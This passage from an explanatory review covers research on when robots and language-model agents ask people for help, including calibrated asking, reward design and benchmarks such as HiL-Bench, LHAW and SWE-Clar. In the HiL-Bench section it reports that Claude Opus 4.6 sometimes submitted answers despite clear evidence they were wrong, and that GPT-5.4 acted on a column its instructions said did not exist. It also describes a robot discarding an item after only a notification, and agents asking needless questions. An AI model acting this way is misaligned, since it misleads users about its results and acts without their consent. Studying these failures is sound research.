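A system that needs help 92% of the time is of little use to someone who wants to leave the robot alone for a whole task. The researchers made the tasks ambiguous on purpose, though, so the rate would probably be lower for everyday requests. KnowNo also asked less than a simpler method that adds options until their combined confidence reaches a set level. That method needed help in every trial and at 72% of steps to complete about as many tasks. *CoFineLLM* (2025) reduces the number of questions further by training the language model to produce smaller prediction sets.

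### What the guarantee takes for granted

KnowNo's guarantee covers the choice of the next step. It extends to the finished task only under several assumptions, including that the text description of the scene is correct. In the sorting test, the vision system had trouble telling toy peanut butter from a toy meat patty, so the researchers avoided putting such items on the table together. In a home, the robot could confidently choose the right food but pick up the wrong one.

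The robot also has to be able to carry out the plan. In an office kitchen, on tasks that included the one with the two bowls, KnowNo planned correctly in 87% of trials, but the robot completed the task in only 76% because its movements succeeded about 86% of the time.

The guarantee holds only if people answer the robot's questions honestly and correctly. If the robot asks in two thirds of trials and one answer in ten is wrong, the success rate could fall by nearly 7 percentage points. The guarantee can also fail under distribution shift, when the scenes the robot meets differ from the calibration scenes.

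### Asking for a takeover instead

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop the assumption that the robot's skills work. Their method, Uncertainty-aware Policy Steering (UPS), checks what the robot's movements would achieve before it chooses whether to act, ask a question or request a takeover.

The robot's policy first proposes ten movement sequences. A world model, which is a learned program, predicts what the cameras would see if the robot carried out each one. A vision-language model then describes these results in words, for example that the block ends up in the right-hand hole. UPS merges descriptions that mean the same thing and adds the option "none of the above". The descriptions are of predicted results of movements the robot can make, whereas the options in KnowNo are plans it may be unable to carry out.

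A vision-language model then scores the options, and conformal prediction selects a set of them. If the set contains one movement, the robot carries it out. If it contains several options, the robot asks a question, rewrites the instruction to include the answer, and checks again. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to take over and show it what to do.

The scores come from considering what the person might want before considering the options:

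*P*(option) = Σ *P*(option | intention) × *P*(intention | instruction)

Suppose someone says "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", and all ten proposed movements put it in the right-hand hole. The model tends to pick that option with great confidence if asked directly. If it first lists the possible intentions, it might assign an 80% probability to the person being right-handed and 20% to the person being left-handed. None of the movements would suit a left-handed person, so "none of the above" gets 20%. If the threshold is 15%, both options are in the set and the robot asks the person which hand they meant. If the person answers "left", only "none of the above" remains, and the robot asks for a human to take over.

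UPS also aims to include every acceptable option in the set when a request has several, while KnowNo aims to include at least one. If a person asks for the cup to go "in a bin" and there are two bins, UPS counts a set with only the left bin as an error. This makes the robot more likely to ask instead of guessing.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on one task in simulation and two with a real robot arm. The simulated task was to place a nut on a peg with the handle facing left or right. The real arm had to put a cup in one of two bins and insert a block into one of two holes. The researchers calibrated the method on 80 instructions, half of them ambiguous, with a target of 85%. The robot was often unable to do what was asked. For 10 of the 40 clear instructions in the cup task's calibration set, none of the ten movements placed the cup as requested.

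The table gives the percentage of ambiguous instructions the robot completed successfully, out of 20 for each task.

| Method | Nut on peg (simulation) | Cup in bin (real arm) |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 25 | 35 |
| Vision-language model chooses a movement, without calibration | 0 | 50 |
| UPS with questions | 55 | 65 |
| UPS after training on takeovers | 65 | 80 |

With 20 trials, a 15-point difference is only three trials, but UPS improved in the same order on both tasks. The uncalibrated model failed completely in simulation, mainly because it rejected movements that would have worked. Having the model reason step by step before scoring didn't solve the problem, because it then often treated everything as ambiguous and asked nearly every time.

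For the last row of the table, the researchers train a small extra model on the takeovers. The model learns the difference between the person's action and the policy's, and adds that difference to the policy's action when it predicts that a correction is needed. UPS applies the model to only half of the proposed movements so that the robot keeps its existing skills. The researchers then recalibrate the system because the robot's behaviour has changed.

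UPS needed less human control than HG-DAgger or EnsembleDAgger. In HG-DAgger, a person watches and takes over when they see trouble, while EnsembleDAgger requests a takeover when several versions of the policy disagree. People were in control for 6% of steps on the cup task with UPS, 10% with HG-DAgger and 16% with EnsembleDAgger. On the block task the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%, and in simulation they were about 6%, 20% and 27%. EnsembleDAgger asks too often because there are many good ways to grasp a cup, so versions of the policy can disagree about the movement even when all of them would succeed. The comparison counts each question as a single step of control, which probably understates the effort of answering, but it also leaves out the time HG-DAgger's operator spends watching.

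After training, UPS completed 85% of all cup tasks. In simulation, it carried out 70% of clear instructions and 65% of ambiguous ones. Both simulation rates are well below the target, but the guarantee covers choosing the right response, which can be a justified request for help that leaves the task unfinished. Counting those requests, UPS responded correctly to 90% of clear instructions and 75% of ambiguous ones.

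The guarantee still depends on accurate predictions. If the world model shows the block sliding into the hole when it would really catch on the edge, UPS will confidently carry out a movement that fails. Yuan and colleagues attribute the weaker results on the nut and block tasks to their world model, which predicted precise contact between objects less reliably.

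## How do robots learn what to ask?

KnowNo can ask a sensible question because a language model has already listed the robot's options from a full description of the scene. A robot that has seen only half of a house doesn't have such a list. If someone asks for a cup, the robot may have to search several rooms before it knows that there are five cups, and then it has to ask a question that narrows down which one the person wants. Most early work on this problem used simulation, where an agent can practise asking questions without tiring people.

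### What agents could ask in simulation

In CVDN, a 2019 dataset of conversations from Thomason and colleagues, one person moved through photographs of real houses to find a room and could type any question to a partner, who saw the best route and answered. The models trained on these conversations only had to work out where to go next from what the two people had said, and didn't ask questions themselves.

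HANNA, which Nguyen and Daumé published the same year, let the agent call for help by signaling that it was lost, but the agent couldn't phrase a question. A simulated assistant replied with directions and a picture of the place to head for.

TEACh (Padmakumar and colleagues, 2021) moved from navigation to household chores, such as making coffee. One person knew the details of the chore, another controlled the robot, and the two could type freely to each other. In DialFRED (Gao and colleagues, 2022), the agent itself chose what to ask during household tasks, and a program answered. But the agent could ask only three types of question: where an object is, what it looks like, and which direction to go.

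IGLU, a series of competitions that began in 2021, used a block world like Minecraft instead of a house. An architect describes a structure in writing and a builder places the blocks. Human builders asked whatever they needed to. For example, one who was told to add a yellow 6 next to a 7 asked where the 6 should start.

### Finding the gap in an instruction

Mehta, Teruel and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment*, tried to get an IGLU builder to determine on its own what to ask. The builder was a small language model with no camera. It took the architect's instructions and a written list of the blocks already in place, and output positions for the new ones, such as "2 left 1 up 3 higher".

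The researchers defined four kinds of hint and trained versions of the builder to use them. A second model learned to predict each hint from the conversation, so the builder could also use predicted hints. To decide what to ask, the builder placed blocks without a hint and then tried again with each predicted hint. If a hint changed the number of blocks by more than a set amount, the builder treated this as a sign of confusion and asked the matching question. Suppose the architect asks for a column, and the builder places one block without a hint but five with the predicted hint "place 5 blocks". It would then ask how many blocks to place.

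The table shows the average reward, which measures how well the new blocks overlap with the target. Without hints it was 1.26.

| Hint | Example | Reward with correct hint | Reward with predicted hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | The block goes in the top left | 1.39 | 1.38 |
| Number | Place three blocks | 1.32 | 0.92 |
| Direction, after a first attempt | Look left | 1.66 | 1.74 |
| Number of errors, after a first attempt | Two blocks are wrong | 1.46 | 1.67 |

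Asking questions barely helped the builder. When it chose its own questions, its reward was 1.29, and its blocks were on average slightly further from the target than without any help. A program generated the answers from the known solution, so bad answers weren't the cause.

Predicted directions did much better than questions, even though only 30% of the predictions were right, compared with 25% for a random choice among four directions. The information in the predictions therefore probably explains little of the gain. Mehta and colleagues suggest that a wrong prediction did little harm because the first attempt was usually wrong too.

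The test for confusion detects whether an answer would change what the builder does, but not whether the change would be an improvement.

### Rewarding useful questions

Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, trained a simulated robot to find the objects a request could refer to and ask about them. In their task, Ask-to-Act, a person wants one particular object but names only its type, as in "bring the cup and place it on the coffee table". The house might contain two red cups, two green ones and a white one. The possible matches can differ in appearance, location, size or a combination of these, and the robot should ask as few questions as it can.

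The researchers used 83 simulated home layouts and 42 kinds of object, such as a red bowl or a blue jug. They trained the robot in 63 of the layouts and tested it in the other 20. The "unseen scenes" test used new layouts but familiar types of ambiguity. The "unseen tasks" test also had harder ambiguities. For example, the robot might have to tell apart three or four objects by appearance after practising with only two.

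The robot's policy was a small model that reads images and text, with half a billion parameters. At each step it chose one of 116 ready-made skills, such as picking up an apple or going to the coffee table, or it wrote a question. It learned by reinforcement learning, with this reward at each step:

*r* = 10 × (task completed) + 2.5 × (subgoal reached) + *r*₃ × (useful question) − 0.05 × (question over budget) − 0.01

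Each bracket is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The budget is normally the smallest number of questions that could identify the object. The useful questions share a total reward of 1, so if the task needs three of them, *r*₃ is 0.33 for each.

Another language model, Llama 3, determined what counted as a subgoal or a useful question. It was given privileged information, a text description of where everything was and which object the person wanted, and used it to list the subgoals and every good sequence of questions in advance. If four cups of different colours stand on one table, the robot earns a reward for asking "Is it the red cup?" but not for asking "Is it on the table?", since the answer wouldn't rule out any of the cups.

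The table compares the trained robot with other systems. The last two columns give the number of questions asked as a multiple of the minimum.

| System | Success, unseen scenes (%) | Success, unseen tasks (%) | Questions, unseen scenes | Questions, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with examples and a full text description of the house | 96.2 | 94.7 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o with examples and a text description of what it has explored | 61.8 | 49.2 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
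| GPT-4o with camera images | 25.2 | 19.8 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Small model, imitating about 40,000 scripted solutions | 48.2 | 34.1 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Small model, reinforcement learning | 89.8 | 65.2 | 2.6 | 2.5 |

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, could solve nearly every task when it knew where everything was, so it was reasonable to let a language model with full knowledge judge the questions. When GPT-4o had to explore, its success rate fell by more than 30 points, and the much smaller trained model outperformed it using only camera images. On unseen tasks, the model that learned by imitation asked fewer questions than the minimum needed to be sure.

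The trained robot asked many unnecessary questions. Ramrakhya and colleagues also calculated an efficiency score, which gives a success 1 point if the robot asked exactly the right number of relevant questions, 1/2 if it was off by one, 1/3 if it was off by two, and so on. Failures score 0. The robot averaged 0.63 on unseen scenes, or about 0.70 per success, so it asked no unnecessary questions in at least 40% of its successes. On unseen tasks it averaged 0.32, the same as GPT-4o given a description of what it had explored. The robot succeeded more often than GPT-4o on these tasks but asked more unnecessary questions.

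The reward partly explains this. Each surplus question brings a penalty of 0.05 and a short delay, while completing the task earns 10, so asking is worthwhile even if it makes success only a few percentage points more likely. The researchers also trained versions that could ask up to four surplus questions without a penalty. These versions asked more questions and succeeded more often, especially on unseen tasks. A designer could adjust the number of penalty-free questions to suit people with more or less patience.

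### Why subgoals weren't enough

A program can check whether the robot has reached the right cup, picked it up and put it on the coffee table, so rewarding only these subgoals would be simpler than also rewarding questions. With only the subgoal rewards, the robot succeeded on 34.9% of unseen scenes and 16.5% of unseen tasks, below the 37.3% and 23.7% it would have achieved by choosing a candidate at random and then moving it perfectly. With a reward only for completing the whole task, the robot never succeeded.

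The robot that learned from subgoals asked 3.8 times as many questions as it needed in unseen scenes, and it hadn't learned which ones were useful. The reward for a good question came only several steps later, when the robot reached the right cup, and a lucky guess brought the same reward. Searching the rest of the house for other cups wasn't directly rewarded either. Rewarding each useful question immediately removes most of this difficulty, but it requires a person or system that can identify useful questions.

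### A simplified conversation

Ask-to-Act makes the conversation much easier than a real one. The robot can ask only yes-or-no questions about the object's appearance, location, or size. The answers come from a language model that knows the target and the scene, and Ask-to-Act treats them as always correct. The movement skills are also ready-made and reliable, so the robot never drops an object after identifying it.

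These limits let the researchers compute all the answers and rewards before training, instead of running another language model during 50 million steps of practice. They expect rewards written by a language model to be less accurate when the robot can ask anything. Real people also answer less reliably than simulated ones.

The yes-or-no format also increases the number of questions. With four cups of different colours, all equally likely, the robot needs one question a quarter of the time, two questions a quarter of the time, and three questions half the time. The average is 2.25 questions, whereas asking "Which colour?" would take one.

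A robot with more freedom can compare questions by information gain, which is how much it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty. With *N* equally likely candidates, the uncertainty is log₂*N* bits, so with five cups it is 2.32 bits. Suppose two cups are red, two are green and one is white. If the robot asks about colour, there is a 4/5 chance that two cups remain (1 bit) and a 1/5 chance that one remains (0 bits). The remaining uncertainty averages 0.8 bits, so the gain is 2.32 − 0.8 = 1.52 bits. If three cups are on the counter and two are on the table, asking about location gains 0.97 bits, so colour is the better question.

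However, the person may not remember the colour. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, point out that a question that is efficient in theory can draw a wrong or hesitant answer, which then takes more questions to resolve. Their method selects questions based on both information gain and how easily a person can answer, and the robot keeps asking until one object remains.

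### Looking before asking

In an example from *OntoPlan* (2026), a system for planning household tasks, someone asks a robot for the new juice they bought yesterday. The robot uses information about the house to find two candidates, but it has to ask the person which one is new. Its question gives the colour and room of each candidate. Three other systems from 2026 divide the work between looking and asking in different ways.

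In *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (Mi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a system called REAL lets the agent choose between exploring the house and asking the user a question. The agent starts with a map of the furniture but doesn't know what objects are in the house. It can go to a piece of furniture, walk around it, search its current view for a type of object, move closer to something, or ask a question in its own words. During training and simulated testing, the user was a language model that gave vague instructions and answered questions based on a set of preferences and what the agent had found so far.

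The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model, first on demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning. It completed 56.9% of the 65 simulated tasks with vague instructions, only two tasks more than Gemini 3 Pro (53.8%), the best commercial model they tested. Gemini 3 Pro did better on all three other groups of tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate on vague instructions from 36.9% to 56.9%, but a second round of demonstrations alone had raised it to 50.8%. Of 100 attempts reviewed, 53 failed, and the most common cause was confusing one object with another (25 times).

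On a real two-armed robot, REAL completed 78.3% of 60 trials but only 55% of those with vague instructions. It also asked fewer questions in those trials, averaging 0.55 per trial, compared with 0.70 and 0.90 in the two groups with clear instructions. The robot therefore asked nothing in at least 45% of the trials where it most needed to ask. One possible reason is that training rewarded asking in tasks with distracting furniture or objects, which can have clear instructions. Ask-to-Act avoids this problem by rewarding a question only if it helps to identify the target.

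*Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (Ravichandran, Diller and colleagues, 2026) describes CLUE, which relies on looking. In one example, a four-legged robot is told to find the barrel with hazardous contents. It builds a map as it moves and searches the map for places that might contain a barrel. It inspects three candidates, finds that one isn't a barrel, pulls tarps off the other two and reads the signs underneath. If a search for a specific term such as "red backpack" finds nothing, the robot can try "backpack" and then "bag".

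CLUE asks a vision-language model questions, such as whether a barrel in the camera image contains something hazardous, but it never asks the person. The researchers tried it once on each of 15 tasks with a real Spot robot, indoors and outdoors, and it completed 13. A version with step-by-step instructions completed 14, and a planner that relied on the first match on the map completed three. Even with so few trials, the gap between CLUE and that planner is good evidence for checking the map's matches.

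The tasks suited this approach because the researchers assumed that the robot could see everything it needed once it looked in the right place. One of the two failures shows the limits of that assumption. When someone wanted something to carry a robot outside, CLUE suggested a packing box instead of a cart. The box fitted its reading of the request, but a short question to the person might have corrected that reading. A different system, also called *CLUE* (Abrini and Chetouani, 2026), does ask people. It detects when an instruction could refer to more than one object by checking which parts of an image a model attends to as it reads the instruction.

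*Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) presents AIDE, which handles requests that state a need without naming an object, such as "I'm thirsty" or "I want to crack walnuts". The robot looks for an object with suitable physical properties, so it might use a heavy book if there is no hammer. If the right object seems to be in view but too far away to recognise, the robot approaches the most promising area. If the object seems to be out of sight, the robot picks a place where it is likely to be, such as a fridge or a drawer.

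In tests on two sets of 200 instructions paired with images, AIDE planned the whole task correctly 83% and 88% of the time. When it couldn't detect the target in the image, it still succeeded in 64% and 65% of cases, while no other system exceeded 12%. A person stepped in only after a failure, to help AIDE choose the object again and explore further. This fixed 41% and 42% of the failures.

The researchers also tried six requests on a real robot arm with wheels. It picked up a cup, a brush, a hammer and a pillow, and it located a Coke in the fridge and tape in a drawer, which it didn't have to pick up. Its choices were correct in at least 96% of camera frames, but six requests are too few to estimate how often it would complete a task. AIDE's approach works best when any suitable object will do. A thirsty person may want tea rather than a Coke, and AIDE has no step for asking which they prefer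 before it acts.

### Asking as a tool call

Thea, the robot system in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), asks a person a question in much the same way as it picks up a bottle, by calling a tool. A harness is the software around a model that supplies its information and carries out its decisions. Thea's design is based on language-model agents that write code. Its tools include going to a place, moving an object, tilting the camera and *query_user*, which sends the person a message and waits for a reply.

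Before each choice, Thea gives the model the latest camera images and a list of known objects with their positions. The model then makes one tool call. If the user wants "the red cup" and the list contains three cups, the model can retrieve a stored picture of each and check the colours. Its instructions are to ask only when the request and the evidence are "genuinely insufficient". It can attach candidate objects and camera views to a question, and it receives the answer in the same form as any other tool result. Wang and colleagues also have the system store settled answers as preferences.

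In one demonstration, a user asked for a bottle of water. The robot went to the pantry, moved 80 centimetres closer for a better view and saw several drinks but no plain water. It sent the message "No plain water; which drink should I bring?" and the user chose orange juice. The robot lined itself up with the bottle, picked it up, checked its grip and delivered the juice.

The logged question didn't list the available drinks, so the user had to know or guess what was in the pantry. By contrast, Yuan and colleagues tell the model that writes their robot's questions to present the options clearly. A Thea designer could add the same rule to the description of *query_user* without retraining. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), which discusses Thea and several other robot harnesses, argues that researchers should publish a harness's setup so that readers can tell what produced a result. This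 matters for asking because a small change in the instructions could make the same model ask much more or much less.

Building asking into the loop is convenient, but it doesn't ensure that the robot will ask at the right time. Thea has no calibrated threshold like KnowNo's, so the timing depends on the model's judgement. The drink demonstration showed that asking can work, but the researchers didn't measure how often the robot asks when it should. Their scored trials tested moving objects to baskets and tables.

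Thea can also use *notify_user*, which sends a message without waiting for a reply. In another demonstration, the robot waited until a desk was unoccupied, consulted its rules for tidying, announced that it would throw away an empty juice bottle and leave everything else alone, and then did so. A notification lets the person object only if they read it in time, and this robot started only when the person had left the desk. That is fine for an empty bottle, but the robot should ask and wait for an answer before throwing away anything the person might want back.

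## How well do language-model agents ask for help?

Thea's designers didn't measure how well it judges when to ask, but other researchers have measured this in language-model agents that write code, query databases or search the web. They usually take tasks that agents can already do, remove some facts from them, and give those facts to a simulated user, a program that the agent can question.

### Tasks with facts removed

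*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues at Scale AI, 2026) introduces 300 tasks of this kind. Half come from SWE-Bench Pro, in which an agent changes the code of a large software project, and half from BIRD, in which it answers a question by writing a SQL database query. Annotators gave each task three to five gaps, 1,131 in all. In 42% of the gaps, a fact is missing, such as how fast a pit stop must be to count as "quick". In 36%, the request is ambiguous, as when it mentions "countries in the Middle East", which people would list differently. In the other 22%, two statements conflict, as when a request for statistics on northern California schools names schools in southern California.

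Each gap needed one exact answer that the agent couldn't find in the files, and a bad guess about any gap had to make the result wrong. The annotators rejected gaps that an experienced programmer would fill by convention, such as by guessing that a program should retry three times. They kept only tasks that models passed at most 5% of the time without asking, and that at least one model passed about 90% of the time when given every fact.

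Most gaps become apparent only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 63% of the gaps in the SQL tasks when it could inspect the database, compared with 11% when it had only the written request.

The agent has instructions to use a tool called *ask_human* for anything it can't resolve itself. Another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, runs the tool by comparing each question with the list of gaps. If the question targets a gap, the tool returns the missing fact, and otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". It rejects questions that are too broad. It also fills at most one gap per question, whereas a human colleague who was asked about two things at once would probably answer both.

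### The Ask-F1 score

Elfeki and colleagues score the questions with two quantities. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a real gap, and recall is the share of the gaps that those questions fill. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent finds four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 4/5 = 80%, but its precision is 4/50 = 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88 = 14.5%. The ordinary average of its precision and recall is 44%. An agent that found the same four gaps with five questions would have an Ask-F1 of 80%.

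An agent that asks one good question and then stops has a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%, which gives it a score of 33%. That is higher than the score of the agent that asks 50 questions, but both would fail the task, because an agent can't pass with a gap still open. The researchers therefore also report how often the agent passes a task in at least one of three attempts.

### Scores in April 2026

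The table gives the results for four models that were current when the paper appeared. All figures are percentages.

| Model | SQL tasks passed: all facts given / agent must ask | Coding tasks passed: all facts given / agent must ask | SQL: recall / precision | Coding: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 87 / 5 | 72 / 3 | 15 / 25 | 26 / 69 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 86 / 17 | 64 / 2 | 23 / 38 | 31 / 61 |
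| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89 / 34 | 88 / 7 | 60 / 47 | 38 / 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91 / 38 | 69 / 12 | 62 / 62 | 36 / 28 |

The best Ask-F1 was 62%, by Claude Opus 4.6 on SQL. On coding no model scored above 42%.

The pass rates are so low partly because the agent needs every missing fact. If Claude Opus 4.6 had a 62% chance of finding each SQL gap, independently of the others, it would find all four in a typical task 0.62⁴ = 15% of the time, and would do so at least once in three attempts 38% of the time. Its actual pass rate was also 38%. The match is partly luck, since the same calculation predicts less than 1% for GPT-5.4 Pro, which passed 17%. But the calculation shows how an agent that finds most of the gaps can still fail most of the tasks.

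Elfeki and colleagues think missing information is harder for models to notice in coding tasks because models know so many common programming patterns. When a task doesn't say what a program should do in some case, a model can fill in what programs usually do. But when an SQL task asks for "overcrowded" schools and the database has no such label, the model has no usual answer to fill in.

The model families failed in different ways. The two GPT models asked between 1.0 and 1.8 questions per task, but tasks had nearly four gaps on average, so they couldn't have succeeded on most of them. They typically acted on a false belief. In one case, GPT-5.4 wrote a query using a column called *economic_resilience*, even though its instructions stated that the column didn't exist in the database.

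Claude Opus 4.6 asked more than four questions per task and often noticed that it was stuck, but it didn't always act on this. In 8 of the 20 SQL failures where it pursued the wrong aim or made something up, it submitted its answer despite clear evidence that the answer was wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per SQL task, fewer than half of them relevant. Without a tool for asking questions, 56% of its errors with other tools were failures to take the decisive step. With it, only 18% were, and most of the errors came from taking that step with the wrong details. A language model sorted these failures, and some groups have fewer than 20 cases, so these patterns are approximate.

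### Newer models

Models have improved a great deal since then. Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the company's public ranking, had these pass rates on 5 December 2026:

| Model | Tasks passed (%) |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3 |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 61.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.0 |
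| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.7 |

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), so the pass rate of its models doubled in eight weeks. The December figures aren't strictly comparable with those from April. Claude Opus 4.6 is listed at 38% in the ranking but 24% in the older commentary on the same page, which gives no reason for the difference. Claude Fable 5.2's pass rate is twice even the higher figure.

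Some of the rise may not come from better questions. Two thirds of the tasks are public, so newer models may have seen them in training. The researchers also used older models to check that the tasks couldn't be passed by guessing, and newer models may guess better. But many of the missing facts are exact values that even a much stronger model couldn't guess, so better questions probably explain most of the improvement.

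The newest models still do worse when they have to ask. In October, Scale Labs reported that Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% and Gemini 4 Argon 99.2% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, a coding test that supplies the necessary facts. On HiL-Bench, they pass 57% and 62%. The two benchmarks use different tasks, and half of HiL-Bench is SQL, so the gap only roughly measures how much trouble the models have with asking. HiL-Bench may also have inherited some faults from the original SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI audited that benchmark in July 2026 and judged about 30% of its tasks broken, some because they were accidentally underspecified. HiL-Bench includes only tasks that a model could solve with full information, which should have removed most of these faults.

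### Training a model to ask

Elfeki and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B, a much smaller open model, by reinforcement learning. The model gained 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. If a task has four gaps and the model asks three questions that each find a different gap and two that are irrelevant, its total reward is 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 3/4 = 1.45.

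This reward does little to discourage poor questions. With four gaps, a question that finds a new one earns 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, so asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of finding one is above about 15%. Precision still improved, as did recall. The model also passed more tasks, although passing was not part of the reward.

A model trained only on SQL tasks also got better at asking for help in coding tasks, and one trained only on coding tasks got better at asking in SQL tasks, though these gains were smaller. Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general skill, noticing what it can't work out alone. It may also have learned what sort of question *ask_human* accepts, since the same program answers in both kinds of task. Each test used only 30 tasks.

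### Why other tests give different answers

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested separately how well agents notice that information is missing and how well they use answers to their questions. They had GPT-4o shorten 500 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, an older coding benchmark, removing most of the code and error messages. In one experiment, agents given the shortened reports had to question a simulated user who knew the full report. Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) then solved 89% as many problems as it did with the full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B (July 2024) solved 54% as many as it did with them.

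In a second experiment, agents got either a full or a shortened report and could choose whether to ask questions. An agent that always asked or never asked would be right half the time. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 74% of the time when its prompt only allowed questions, and 89% when the prompt described them as critical to success. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any prompt. When encouraged to ask, Llama asked questions for more than 90% of the full reports. A prompt can therefore make a model ask more often without making it better at judging when to ask.

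The shortened reports left out more detail than real users' vague reports typically do, which should have made the gaps easier to spot. The researchers also counted only questions asked in the first three turns, so an agent that read the code for longer before asking would have appeared to miss the gap.

Removing a fact from a task doesn't always affect whether agents succeed. Pu, Lee and Denton (2026) tested this in *LHAW* by running agents on 285 altered versions of tasks in coding, office work and the use of online tools. They labelled a version "outcome-critical" if agents consistently failed it without help, "divergent" if results varied between attempts, and "benign" if agents succeeded anyway. A question about a benign gap is a needless interruption. HiL-Bench can't detect these interruptions because all its gaps are critical.

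On these tasks GPT-5.2 asked much more often than the other models. The answers restored its coding performance to its level with full instructions, but each of its questions helped less than one from Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro. So GPT-5.2 seems to ask too much in LHAW, while slightly newer OpenAI models seem to ask too little in HiL-Bench. The models differ, but the tests probably account for part of this, because a task with four critical gaps requires more questions than a task with one benign gap, which requires none.

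Designers can also have one agent notice missing information and another write the code. *Ask or Assume?* (2026), by Edwards and Schuster, compared such a system with a single agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a version of SWE-bench Verified with details removed, the single agent solved 61.2% of the problems and the divided system solved 69.4%, close to the rate with full instructions. *CONTRA* (2026), which uses the divided system for comparison, describes the added agent as an "intent agent" that reviews each proposed action and requests clarification when needed.

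An agent fixing code may treat every obstacle as something to fix, whereas an agent that only reviews the work has less reason to continue without asking. The second agent also adds computation and another check of the work, which might have improved results even without questions. The two-agent system asked few questions on simple problems and more on complex ones, which suggests that it wasn't just asking more often on every problem.

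Two tests from October 2026 give quite different impressions of GPT-6 Astra. In *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents build new software for a simulated client. The 100 tasks come from jobs on the freelance site Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The instructions require the agent to clarify the critical details before it starts coding, and it gets no help afterwards. GPT-6 Astra's software passed every check in 67% of tasks, the highest rate among the nine models tested.

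The researchers also varied how much information two of the models could get. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% of tasks when it couldn't ask questions, 49% when it could, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. GLM-5.3 Flash passed 5%, 39% and 71%. Asking questions therefore closed more than half of the gap between the lowest and highest pass rates, but about a quarter of the tasks were too hard for the models even with complete requirements. Agents also didn't always understand the answers they received. Depending on the model, they misdescribed between 3% and 6% of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained.

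In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), agents operate a computer for simulated users with varied habits. Users mostly left out requirements when they wanted information, yet GPT-6 Astra asked a question in only 23.0% of those cases. Claude Opus 5.5 asked in 11.8%, and no other model asked in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked, only 24% were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already said and the rest had nothing to do with any requirement. A model that does well when it is told to ask for clarification may still rarely ask a useful question in everyday work.

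### When an answer comes too late

A good question can still come too late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* measured this with 84 of the LHAW tasks. The researchers turned off the agents' ability to ask and instead sent them the missing fact after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions that the agent normally needed with full instructions. The message opened with a phrase such as "By the way, I should have mentioned".

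They reasoned that an answer loses value as the agent commits itself. If *C* is the share of the actions so far that depended on the missing fact, then

value of the answer now ≤ value at the start × (1 − *C*)

Suppose knowing the fact from the start would raise the chance of success by 40 percentage points, and three quarters of the agent's actions so far depended on it. Learning it now can add at most 10 points. The formula assumes those actions can't be undone, which is more accurate for sending an email than for writing a line of code.

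The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents passed in at least one of three attempts, pooled over three or four models from 2025. MCP-Atlas tests the use of online tools. In each task, the agent was missing information about what to deliver ("goal"), which data to use ("input"), or a rule or limit ("constraint").

| Missing fact | Known from the start | After 10% | After 30% | After 50% | After 70% | After 90% | Never |
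|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 81 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 56 |

On MCP-Atlas, an agent that learned the goal after 10% of its work did almost as well as one that knew it from the start, but learning it after 70% didn't help. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so 10% means the first or second action. On coding tasks, even an answer near the end helped considerably, presumably because an agent can go back and edit its code.

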